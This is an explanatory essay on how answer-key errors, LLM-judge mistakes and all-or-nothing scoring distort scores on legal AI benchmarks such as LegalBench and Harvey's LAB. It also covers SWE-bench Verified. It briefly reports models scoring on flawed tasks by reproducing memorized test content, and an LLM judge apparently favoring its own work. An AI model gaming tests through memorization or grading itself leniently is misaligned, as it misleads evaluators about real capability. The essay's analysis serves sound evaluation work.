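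The lawyers should also check a random sample of the answers that the grader marked correct. Errors in the answer key can raise a model's score as well as lower it, but a review limited to failures can only revise the score upward.

It takes less work to look for questions where most models agree with each other and disagree with the key. This is a reasonable way to find suspicious questions, but it doesn't prove that the key is wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) tried it on cybersecurity tests, flagging questions where at least half of the models chose the same "wrong" answer. An AI system with access to authoritative sources then checked about 1,000 of them. It judged the key wrong in 23.8% of cases and right in 65.4%, and most of the rest were uncertain. So when the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key, they were usually making the same mistake. The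 proportions could be different in law, where more questions are debatable.

Since the CaseLaw questions are private, only Vals AI and its partners can do any of this.

### Errors in legal answer keys

Public legal tests have had more outside scrutiny, and reviewers have found many errors. One early example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports errors in more than 10% of the professional law questions its reviewers examined. The errors it describes across the test include wrong answers in the key, unclear questions and questions with more than one correct answer.

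If a flawless model lost a point for each of those errors, it would score below 90% on professional law. But the models did about as well on the faulty law questions as on the sound ones, or even better. A model that reasons correctly should rarely match a wrong key, so the researchers suggest that the models may have memorized the answers. Memorization can therefore push scores above the ceiling for correct reasoning, and a test maker who knows that ceiling should be suspicious of any model that exceeds it.

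*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a suite of 47 contract-review cases, one of which had an answer key that required the model to flag a period in a standard preamble as a fatal compliance violation. No sensible reviewer would do that, so the best honest score was 46 out of 47, and a perfect score would have been a warning sign. In another case, a software bug had changed the label on an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses to "compliant", and the model lost credit for correctly pointing out the missing clauses.

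*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) examines a LegalBench task that supplies tax law and the facts of a case and asks how much tax someone owes. The published scoring code deletes decimal points before it reads the number. If the key says $259,487 and a model answers $259,487.13, the code reads the answer as 25,948,713 and marks it wrong. It would accept $2,594.87, a hundredth of the correct amount. The code also marks every answer wrong when the correct amount is zero.

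Xiao and Cai tested the scorer by submitting the answer key itself, which scored 92 out of 96. Any test maker can use this simple check to find part of a ceiling. The scoring errors affected real models far more, because the models often wrote out the cents. Three models scored 8 or 9 out of 96 with the original code. After Xiao and Cai fixed the code, the same responses scored between 87 and 91, and the order of the models changed.

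The tax amounts in the key were correct, and the error affects only one task out of 162. If a tester used the faulty code and weighted every task equally, it would lower a model's overall score by about half a point. That is still a lot compared with the 1.3 points between first and fifth place on the Vals AI leaderboard, although Vals AI may use different scoring code. The error can also hide progress, because a new model that is better at law but writes out cents more often would lose points on this task, which could cancel its gains on others.

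Another LegalBench task asks whether a taxpayer named Alice owes $24,056 under a section of the tax code, but the excerpt it provides stops just before the table of rates. The key's answer is correct under the full statute, which sets her tax at $17,544 plus 31% of her income above $76,400. A model given only the excerpt can answer reliably only if it learned the rates in training.

But when Xiao and Cai worked through the rules for LegalBench's questions on federal court jurisdiction, every label matched. They chose which tasks to examine in detail, and no legal experts took part in the review, so their findings don't give an error rate for LegalBench as a whole. The 8 points of unfixable error in the earlier calculation could be too high or too low.

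An answer key can also be correct but too crude to show an improvement. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) examined how four models answered questions from Taiwan's bar exam. The models often chose the right answer but cited the wrong legal provision, and often cited the right provision but chose the wrong answer. Under a key that lists only the answers, the first case earns full credit. A new model that got the same questions right for the correct legal reasons would get the same score, even though a lawyer would find its work much more useful.

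Rubrics for longer work have the same kinds of errors. Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from its private test set and replaced one source document that didn't match its task. The test uses all-pass scoring, so one unsolvable criterion makes a task impossible to pass. Flawless work could have passed only 103 of the 120 tasks (86%) if the 17 criteria were all in different tasks, or 119 if they were all in the same one. The best models pass only about a quarter of the tasks even on the corrected version, so even an 86% ceiling wouldn't explain the low scores. The errors could still have made a model fail some tasks that it would otherwise have passed.

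### What happened with SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of a ceiling comes from software. Each task in SWE-bench Verified is based on a real problem in an open-source program. The model changes the program's code, and automated tests check whether the change works. OpenAI built this version in 2024 because the original SWE-bench had too many faulty tasks. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, three engineers per task, and OpenAI kept 500.

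Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose quickly at first and then slowed, with the best going from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

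The most common flaw was a test that required details missing from the task description. In one task, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the description. A model could fix the problem and still fail because it had given the function a different name. In other tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

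The flawed share of 59.4% is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could pass any of them and all the other tasks were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score was 80.9%, less than 3 points below that, so a much better model would have gained very little. The slowdown in scores was therefore weak evidence that coding ability was improving more slowly.

However, some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, or 6.2% of the test. In one case, its written reasoning included an option that the task description didn't ask for, which it had apparently memorized from the program's release notes. OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. It concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test during training, and stopped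 reporting its models' scores.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, instead, but then found similar problems there. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Yet the best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the test.

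This is possible because models can still pass some broken tasks. Some have tests so lenient that an incomplete solution passes, a problem the engineers found in 9.4% of all tasks. Models can also guess or recall an unstated requirement. Subtracting the share of flawed tasks from 100% therefore gives only a rough estimate of the ceiling, and the real one may be higher. The same applies to the 103-task figure for Harvey's test, since an LLM judge may mistakenly pass a criterion that no work could meet.

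## How automated graders hide improvement

Even when a rubric is correct, a grader has to decide whether each piece of work meets it. On long legal assignments, the grader is often an LLM judge. Like a bad answer key, a judge that makes mistakes lowers the highest score a model can reach and shrinks the gaps between models. It can erase a gap if it misgrades the better model's work more often.

### Inside one judge call

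In one case from micro1's *LegalReasonBench*, a set of 50 legal matters that practicing lawyers wrote to test AI models, a trial court refused to give the jury a requested instruction. The right standard for reviewing this refusal is *de novo*, which means deciding the question afresh. Models tended instead to apply "abuse of discretion," a more deferential standard that often comes up with jury instructions.

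Suppose a model writes a memo on this matter, and one criterion in the rubric is that the memo applies de novo review. The testing software sends an LLM judge the memo, the criterion and some grading instructions, but not the name of the model that wrote the memo. The judge has to find the relevant passage, which could be one sentence in 10,000 words, and interpret it. If the memo states that review is de novo in one paragraph but defers to the trial court in the next, the judge has to decide whether that meets the criterion. It answers yes or no, and the software converts the answer into points.

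The judge can make mistakes at each step. It may miss the passage, or reject a sound analysis for not using the words "de novo". Both mistakes produce a false fail. It may also pass a memo that names the right standard without applying it, which is a false pass.

micro1 designed its grading to avoid some known problems. Models submit plain text files, since a judge can't always see everything in other formats. Each criterion gets its own call, since judges become less reliable when they grade many criteria at once. With 2,236 criteria, three judges and three runs of each assignment, that comes to about 20,000 calls for every model tested. The judging costs $2 to $7 per matter, far less than lawyers would charge.

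### What grading errors do to a score

Let p be the true pass rate, the share of items on which a model's work is good enough. Let a be the chance that good work passes and b the chance that bad work passes. Good work adds ap to the score and bad work adds b(1 − p), so on average the tester sees a score of

s = ap + b(1 − p) = b + (a − b)p

A model whose work is all correct (p = 1) scores a, which is the ceiling. A model that gets everything wrong (p = 0) scores b. Between these two points, the measured gain equals the real gain multiplied by a − b.

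If a judge passes 95% of good work and 10% of bad work, a new model that raises the true pass rate from 90% to 96% raises the score from 86.5% to 91.6%, so an improvement of 6 percentage points looks like 5.1. The table compares this judge with four other hypothetical graders of the same two models.

| Grader | a | b | Score, old model | Score, new model | Visible gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
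| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.00 | 90.0% | 96.0% | 6.0 |
| Fairly accurate | 0.95 | 0.10 | 86.5% | 91.6% | 5.1 |
| Strict | 0.70 | 0.05 | 63.5% | 67.4% | 3.9 |
| Generous | 0.98 | 0.60 | 94.2% | 96.5% | 2.3 |
| Passes everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The generous judge hides more improvement here than the strict one. It passes 60% of bad work, so a model's score rises little when it replaces bad work with good. Smaller score gains also take more questions to detect. The fairly accurate judge requires about twice as many questions as a perfect grader, and the generous judge requires nearly five times as many.

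*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that raw scores from an LLM judge are too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. For the fairly accurate judge, scores go from too high to too low at a true pass rate of 67%. Models therefore look closer together on a leaderboard than they really are.

However, a judge with constant error rates can't make steady progress look flat. As long as a is clearly higher than b, the score rises whenever the model improves. A 6-point gain would show up as less than 1 point only if a − b were below 0.17, which would make the judge little better than chance.

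A completely flat score usually requires the judge's error rates to differ between the models. Suppose the fairly accurate judge passes 95% of the old model's good work but only 90% of the new model's. The new model then scores 86.8% against the old one's 86.5%, so a 6-point improvement shows up as 0.3 points. This could happen if the new model more often reaches the right result by a method that isn't in the reference answer. The score can also overstate progress if the new model's mistakes are harder to spot, because the judge then passes a larger share of its bad work.

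### Correcting the score

A tester who knows a and b can undo the compression by solving the formula for p:

p = (s − b)/(a − b)

For the score of 91.6%, this gives (0.916 − 0.10)/0.85, or 96%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

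To estimate a and b, experts grade a sample of the items that the judge also graded. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example from outside law, in which a judge decided whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. It recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, so a was 0.871 and b was 0.032. With those rates, the correction raises a raw figure of 50% to 56%. The researchers applied it to 65,704 pairs and noted that it assumes the same error rates throughout. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing systems instead treat the judge's output as the truth or rely on rules of thumb.

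The correction fails when a and b differ between the models. If the grader passes only 90% of the new model's good work, a tester who corrects the model's score with the old model's a of 0.95 gets a pass rate of 90.4%, when the true rate is 96%. If the grader passes only 88%, the corrected rate is 88.1%, and the new model wrongly appears worse than the old one.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. LLM judges graded two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers. On biology questions, one judge's a − b was 0.18 for Gemma and 0.53 for Qwen. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same error rates, the worse model came out ahead with high confidence. Raw verdicts were also misleading on math questions, where another judge's verdicts put the two models 4.6 points apart when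 the true gap was 0.3 points.

Lee and colleagues show that testers can use one set of expert labels for several models if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. This would save a lot of expert time, but Fiedler points out that testers can check this condition only by collecting expert labels for each model, which uses up much of the time saved.

Separate labels for each model are expensive. Suppose experts grade 100 good and 100 bad answers from each of the two models in the example, and the judge is equally accurate on both. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a margin of error of about 7 points on the corrected difference, even with unlimited test questions, so the tester still couldn't be sure that the 6-point improvement was real.

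A judge that is no more accurate than the model it grades can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) cites a paper on this limit by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, subtitled "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data". For example, suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge errs on 10% of all its answers, always by rejecting good ones. The judge then rejects 20% of the answers, and each rejection is as likely to be the judge's mistake as the model's. The largest possible reduction in expert labels equals the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, which is 44% in this case.

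This limit matters most for the newest models, since they may be stronger than any available judge. But checking a memo against an expert's rubric is easier than writing the memo, so a weaker judge can still grade accurately.

### How closely judges match experts

Testers often defend an LLM judge by reporting how often it agrees with experts, but this percentage can mislead. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that passes everything agrees with a perfect expert 90% of the time, but its scores would stay the same even if the model improved. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

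In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges across about 541,000 judgments. On a widely used set of chatbot comparisons, 85% agreement with humans corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. Two of the judges were highly consistent from one run to the next but strongly favored answers in a particular position, so a consistent judge can still be biased. Earlier research had found that LLM judges preferred longer answers, but this bias was very small in all 21.

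On professional work, some LLM judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) collected 1,100 law and finance tasks, with rubrics, from 182 professionals for *PRBench*. To choose a judge, the researchers had two experts and three LLMs grade answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 of the tasks, one criterion at a time. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. Each LLM's average kappa with the experts was 0.603 for o4-mini, 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

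This is a strong argument for LLM judges, since the realistic alternative is an expert who also makes mistakes. But it doesn't settle whether the judges hide improvement. Two experts may err in opposite directions, so their errors partly cancel, while a judge with the same kappa errs in the same direction every time.

Studies of law exams are also encouraging. When LLMs had a detailed rubric, their grades on essay questions in four subjects from top-30 American law schools correlated with the human grader's at up to 0.93.

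In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), three reviewers graded each of 45 solutions to German law cases without knowing who wrote them. The LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, gave an average grade only 0.01 points below the reviewers' average on a 100-point scale. On single solutions it was off by 10.8 points on average, but the reviewers' own highest and lowest grades for the same solution differed by an average of 23.9 points. When the researchers ranked 12 AI systems with five other judges, the order stayed nearly the same.

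The judge did worse on LLM-written solutions, which matter most for tracking AI progress. Its correlation with the reviewers was 0.76 on human-written solutions and 0.64 on LLM-written ones. In a formal test of whether it could replace a reviewer, it matched or beat three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions but none on LLM-written ones. All six judges did worse on the LLM-written work. Only 15 of the 45 solutions came from LLMs, so this finding is tentative, but a difference like this could make a correction fail.

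A stable ranking of 12 systems is also weak evidence about a near-tie between two, because most of the 12 were far apart. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared AI research tools from Google and OpenAI on 65 questions. Google's tool led by 7.2 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, which was statistically significant, and by 3.9 points with Gemini 3 Flash, which was not. A tester who used only Gemini 3 Flash might have called the two tools equal.

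Correlation also can't show whether a judge compresses scores into a narrow range. If a judge gave every exam 85 points plus a tenth of its true score, the judge's grades would correlate perfectly with the true scores, but every improvement would shrink by 90%.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment on the same case. The official examiners and GPT-4o both graded the judgments. GPT-4o's prompt listed criteria from the examiners' documents.

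| Model | Examiners' score (out of 100) | GPT-4o's score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

A candidate needed 50 to pass. The gap between Bielik and GPT-4.1 shrank from 29 points under the examiners to 3 under GPT-4o, although the two graders' scores had a correlation of 0.80. They disagreed most about the use of legal provisions, where the examiners gave every model 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave every model 28. The models had cited irrelevant or nonexistent articles in a convincing legal style. The study covers only one case and three answers, so it can't show how common such failures are, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But a grader like this would hide nearly all of the progress from a very poor judgment to a mediocre one.

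In finance, *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) asked models to build complete financial models in spreadsheets, work that took human experts an average of 18 hours. Experts graded the results on 10 tasks, spending over 2.5 hours on each. The LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, consistently gave higher grades than the experts did, even with a detailed rubric. The rubric did raise the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.20 to 0.62. The researchers also found signs that the judge favored its own work.

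An automated judge can hide progress by inflating scores for bad work more than for good work, as the Polish judge did. If a judge instead adds 10 points to every score, the gaps between models stay the same until scores reach the top of the scale.

### When experts disagree

All of this treats the expert's grade as correct, but experts often disagree. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams. On an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest grades for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average. Some of that spread is presumably random, but experts can also have good reasons to disagree.

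*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared how three trained Thai bar examiners and 26 LLM judges graded the same 15 essay answers to three questions. Every grader had the question, the official grading rules and a model answer. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three leading LLMs, which makes the LLMs look like the more reliable graders.

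Nearly all of the difference came from one question about whether a company director's act binds the company. Some candidates reached the right result but cited only the general rule and omitted the good-faith exception that decided the case. The grading rules don't specify how many points to deduct for this omission. Two examiners treated it as a modest flaw and gave 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third thought it made the reasoning nearly worthless and gave 1 or 2. On the ten answers to the other two questions, the examiners agreed with one another as closely as the LLMs agreed among themselves, with an alpha of 0.75 for both groups.

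Of the 26 LLM judges, 22 scored the disputed answers at or near the lenient examiners' level, and three scored them between the lenient and strict levels. One came close to the strict examiner but didn't consistently grade that low. The LLMs therefore agreed closely with each other because most of them graded like the lenient examiners. Stronger models were no more likely to grade strictly. Only one examiner was strict, so the study can't show how common strict grading is in the profession. But a test maker who picks the LLM judge that agrees best with a panel of experts will tend to get one that grades like the panel's majority.

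The choice between the lenient and strict readings affects how much progress a test can show. Suppose a new model learns to cite the good-faith exception, and its answers now earn 9 or 10 points from everyone. Its score on this question rises by 2 or 3 points under the lenient reading and by about 8 under the strict one. Lawyers who agree that the new answer is better could still disagree about how much the model has improved, and a test with a lenient judge would show only the smaller gain.

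### Whether more judges help

Many testers take a majority vote or an average from a panel of judges. This works well against random error, such as when a judge misses a sentence it would have caught on another run. Suppose three judges each pass 95% of good work and 10% of bad work, and their mistakes are independent. By majority vote, they pass 99.3% of good work and 2.8% of bad work, so a 6-point improvement shows up as 5.8 points, compared with 5.1 for one judge. Adding questions makes the score more precise, but a single judge would still shrink the gain to 5.1 points.

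A panel can't remove a bias that its judges share. If every judge rejects a sound argument because the reference answer doesn't mention it, the panel will reject it too. A vote also doesn't resolve a real disagreement among experts. It picks the more popular view, and the score doesn't reflect the other one. Averaging the experts' grades reflects both views, but the result may be a compromise that none of them holds.

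A panel therefore helps less the more often its judges make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured this on 5,003 grading decisions from seven benchmarks, none of them legal. They compared three LLM judges with Jev, a different kind of model that outputs only probabilities for the permitted answers. On 84 of Jev's most confident mistakes, 96.0% of the 252 LLM verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the mistakes had been independent. For a second model of Jev's type, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%.

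Combining the judges' verdicts didn't significantly beat the most accurate single judge. But not all of these repeated answers are clearly wrong. Among items rated by several people, most of Jev's confident mistakes were on ones the raters disagreed about. Some of the overlap may therefore be the Thai pattern again, with the judges all on one side of a real dispute.

micro1 uses a panel of three judges from different companies: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They were unanimous on 77% to 79% of the criteria, depending on which model's work they were grading. Rescoring the benchmark with any one of them would move no model's average by more than about six points. That is reassuring for large gaps, but four models in the middle of the leaderboard are within a point of each other, and the order there depends on the judge.

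micro1 also reports that each judge agreed with the majority more than 90% of the time. This adds little, because it follows from the share of unanimous verdicts. When three judges split, only one can be in the minority, so a 22% split rate means that each judge dissents about 7% of the time on average.

The judges showed little sign of favoring their own companies' models. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the strictest judge of every model, including itself. A strict judge could still be more lenient toward its own company's models, but Gemini's pass rate was about 8 points below the other judges' average for Google's models and 7 to 10 points below it for other companies' models, so any favoritism was small.

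If the three judges' mistakes were independent and equally common, 78% unanimity would mean that each judge is wrong about 8% of the time and the majority less than 2%. But if the judges share mistakes, as the judges outside law did, some of the unanimous verdicts are wrong too, and we can't tell how many from the agreement figures. micro1 reports no comparison with human graders, so lawyers would have to regrade a sample to find out. LegalReasonBench gives partial credit, so a wrong verdict changes only part of a task's score, whereas under all-pass scoring a single false fail loses the whole task.

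## How all-or-nothing scoring changes the picture

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) uses all-pass scoring, so a document that misses a single criterion earns nothing. In November 2026, the best model on one LAB leaderboard met 96.3% of the criteria but completed only 27.1% of the tasks. The same documents can therefore be used to argue that models have nearly mastered this kind of legal work or that they usually fail at it, depending on which figure is reported.

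### What LAB asks for

Harvey released LAB in May 2026 with 1,250 tasks from 24 practice areas and more than 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. The company started with real client matters and broke them into assignments a partner would give an associate. The instructions average only 50 words, so the agent has to work out from the files what its document should cover.

In the task about the sale of a software company, for example, the rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues that the test makers planted in the data room. Each issue has four to nine criteria, which check the facts, the severity rating, the money at stake and the recommended action. Some criteria are simple, such as whether the report says that a license stops being exclusive after the sale. Others require reading several contracts together and reconciling their conflicting definitions of a change of control.

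The November scores come from Harvey's private set of 120 tasks, not from these public ones. In the version Vals AI runs, two LLM judges, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade every submission. Each judge's score is the share of tasks for which it marked every criterion as met, and the final score is the average of the two. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, got 65 passes out of a possible 240, one per judge on each task.

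### Whether nearly complete work deserves credit

Grupen and colleagues defend all-pass scoring by pointing to how law firms review important work. A report that finds eight of the ten risks in a deal is "not 80% useful", they argue, because a missed risk could change the deal's economics, force the team to redo its analysis or cause trouble after closing.

The argument is strongest for omissions. A partner reading a memo can correct a bad sentence but can't tell that a contract was left out. Someone has to go through the data room again to find the omission, so the memo saves little time.

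But a report can score zero for much less than missing two whole risks. The criteria also cover severity ratings and formatting choices, so a report that analyzes all nine issues correctly can fail for rating one of them "medium" instead of "high", a mistake a partner could fix in a minute. An associate who met 99% of the criteria, with the misses scattered at random, would fail almost half of the tasks, though few partners would call that associate useless.

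Guha (2026) objects more broadly in *LegalBench2* that legal work is better or worse rather than right or wrong, and that experts may reasonably disagree about which of two answers is better. The paper lists LAB among the benchmarks that treat quality as binary. Partial credit wouldn't fully answer this objection, because the criterion pass rate still counts yes/no verdicts, and a memo could meet all 57 criteria and still be poorly argued.

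Which score is more useful depends on whether someone will check the work. A firm that wants to send out documents unchecked needs the all-or-nothing score, which measures how often everything is right. If a lawyer will review the draft, the criterion pass rate is more informative, and it would be more useful still if serious omissions counted for more than formatting errors.

### From 96% of criteria to 27% of tasks

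If a model meets each criterion independently with probability p, it meets all k criteria in a rubric with probability pᵏ. For Gemini 4 Argon on a 60-criterion rubric, that is 0.963⁶⁰, or about 10%. The table compares this prediction with the November results for several models.

| Model | Criteria met | Tasks completed, predicted | Tasks completed, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 10% | 27.1% |
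| Wonder Full | 96.1% | 9% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 95.7% | 7% | 21.3% |
| Muse Ember | 95.5% | 6% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.8% | 4% | 17.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 4% | 16.3% |

All six models completed far more tasks than predicted, which suggests that their failures cluster in certain tasks. One likely reason is that some tasks are harder than others. If Gemini 4 Argon met 99% of the criteria on half of the tasks and 93.6% on the other half, its average would still be 96.3%, but it would complete about 28% of the tasks.

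The rubrics may also vary in length. Suppose half of them have 20 criteria and half have 100. The average is still 60, but a model with a 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion would complete about 25% of the tasks, mostly the ones with short rubrics. So differences in length could explain nearly all of the gap, even if the tasks were equally difficult.

Criteria about the same issue can also fail together, since an agent that never opens a contract will miss every criterion about it. If all failures came as whole issues, a task with nine issues would give the model only nine chances to fail, and Gemini 4 Argon would complete 0.963⁹, or 71%, of such tasks. Its actual rate is much closer to 10% than to 71%. The best models therefore probably seldom overlook a whole issue, and more often find it but get a detail or two wrong.

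The two scores also rank models and areas of law differently. Muse Ember meets fewer criteria than Wonder Full but completes more tasks. Averaged over all the models on the leaderboard, the criterion pass rate is highest in intellectual property and corporate mergers, both at 94.8%, but models complete the largest share of tasks in energy and natural resources, at 30.5%.

### The same progress on two scales

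Suppose a developer releases six models in a row, and each makes half as many errors as the one before. If each task has 60 independent criteria, the models would score as follows.

| Model | Criteria met | Gain (points) | Tasks completed | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | | 0.0% | |
| 2 | 90.0% | 10.0 | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 95.0% | 5.0 | 4.6% | 4.4 |
| 4 | 97.5% | 2.5 | 21.9% | 17.3 |
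| 5 | 98.8% | 1.3 | 47.0% | 25.1 |
| 6 | 99.4% | 0.6 | 68.6% | 21.6 |

Every model in the series cut errors by the same proportion, but progress looks different depending on the scoring method. Progress seems to be slowing when measured by the criterion pass rate, while the all-pass rate barely changes at first and then seems to rise sharply. A forecaster who saw only one column could easily predict a plateau or a breakthrough that the other column contradicts.

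Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports results for 28 models that the company, an independent tester, ran on its own version of LAB in July. Most of the models met a majority of the criteria, but 13 had an all-pass rate of zero, so that rate couldn't show any differences among them.

The all-pass rate widens the gaps between top models. In the November results, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are 1.7 points apart on criteria and 10.8 points apart on completed tasks. But wider gaps aren't necessarily easier to measure. With 120 tasks, a score of 27% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the 10.8-point gap is only about two standard errors of the difference between the scores.

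Very low scores contain even less information. In *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) gave GPT-5.5 an overall score of 2.1%, or about 2.5 of 120 tasks. They also reported that it led all other models in work for regulated and emerging companies, and concluded that different models suit different areas of law. That may be true, but GPT-5.5's lead can rest on at most two or three completed tasks.

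### How small grading errors add up

Under all-or-nothing scoring, flawless work passes a task only if the judge correctly marks all of its dozens of criteria as met. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that a document meets, and its mistakes are independent. Flawless work would pass a 60-criterion task only 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰). If the judge wrongly fails 2%, flawless work would pass about 30% of the time. With partial credit, the same two judges would give flawless work average scores of 99% and 98%.

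The ceiling also depends on the length of the rubric. With a 1% false-fail rate per criterion, flawless work passes 82% of the time on a rubric with 20 criteria and 37% of the time on one with 100. Adding criteria therefore lowers the ceiling, even if every new criterion is sound.

False passes inflate an all-pass score much less, because a flawed document passes only if the judge misses every flaw. A judge that misses 10% of flaws would pass a document with three flaws about once in 1,000.

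*Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents* (Trivedy, Broekhuizen et al., 2026) provides some evidence about how accurate LAB's judges are. Researchers from Harvey and the software company LangChain ran an agent on 40 of the public tasks and had several LLMs grade its work on all 2,348 criteria. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdict on 95.7% of the criteria and disagreed on about 100, or two or three per task. The researchers suspect that some criteria are too loosely specified for models to apply consistently.

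Cheaper judges can be far more lenient. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 48.4% of the criteria that Opus had failed. Trivedy and colleagues worried most about such false passes, which makes sense for a law firm that uses a judge to check documents, since a lawyer can review anything the judge rejects. False fails are the bigger problem for a benchmark with all-pass scoring. Even a judge as lenient as Haiku would pass a document with three independent flaws only about 11% of the time, while a strict judge that wrongly fails 1% of the criteria can fail flawless work on nearly half of the tasks.

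The disagreement between GPT-5.5 and Opus isn't enough to determine how often either one wrongly fails a criterion. If each judge were the stricter one in half of the disagreements, and the stricter verdict were always wrong, each would have a false-fail rate of about 2%. If the stricter verdict were always right, the only false fails would be those both judges made, so the rate could be close to zero.

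The November scores help limit how often the judges could have failed correct work. The judges failed 3.7% of Gemini 4 Argon's criteria in total, including its real errors. In energy and natural resources they failed only 1.5%, so the rate of false fails there can't have been higher than that. A 2% rate everywhere would also be hard to reconcile with the all-pass score. At that rate, flawless work would pass 30% of the time, so the model's score of 27.1% would mean that about 90% of its documents were flawless. All of its real errors, which average about one per task, would then have to be in the remaining 10%.

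A 1% rate fits the scores more easily, and it would mean that Gemini 4 Argon did flawless work on about half of the tasks, not 27%. It would also nearly halve any measured improvement. A new model that did flawless work on 60% of the tasks instead of 50% would score only about 5.5 points higher, which is hard to distinguish from noise on a 120-task test.

These calculations assume the judge is equally likely to err on every criterion, but it may repeatedly misjudge the same badly worded ones. A 1% error rate means an average of 0.6 mistakes per 60-criterion task. If the mistakes came three to a task, they would spoil only one task in five, and the ceiling would be 80% instead of 55%. Lawyers could check for such clustering by reviewing the tasks on which a strong model failed just one or two criteria, since a single wrong verdict there can change the result.

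Harvey's use of two judges doesn't much raise the score flawless work can expect, because each judge applies the all-pass rule before the scores are averaged. Having the judges vote on each criterion first would help more. Suppose three judges each wrongly fail 2% of criteria, independently. By majority vote they would wrongly fail only about 0.1%, and flawless work would pass 93% of 60-criterion tasks instead of 30%. The real improvement would be smaller, since LLM judges often make the same mistakes.

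### Perfect scores and consistency on other tests

BigLaw Bench, an earlier Harvey benchmark with shorter tasks, gives partial credit. Harvey's *GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 91.7%, up from 91.0% for GPT-5.4. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey on GPT 5.5, Clio vs the Status Quo, Legal Innovators +* (2026) called the 0.7-point gain "Not a huge leap". But GPT-5.5 got a perfect score on only 43% of the tasks. It scored above 0.80 on 87% of them and never below 0.50, so most of its imperfect answers needed only minor corrections.

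GPT-5.5 must have averaged about 85% on the tasks it didn't answer perfectly. If a later model answered enough of those perfectly to raise the share of perfect answers from 43% to 60%, the average score would rise by only about 2.5 points, though lawyers might well notice that many more documents needed no correction.

Harvey (2026) reports both kinds of score for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which got 92.7% on BigLaw Bench and 2.5% on LAB. The scoring rule explains only part of that difference, because LAB's tasks are also longer and require the model to find its own material. GPT-5.5's scores of 91.7% and 43% show the rule's effect more clearly because both come from the same answers.

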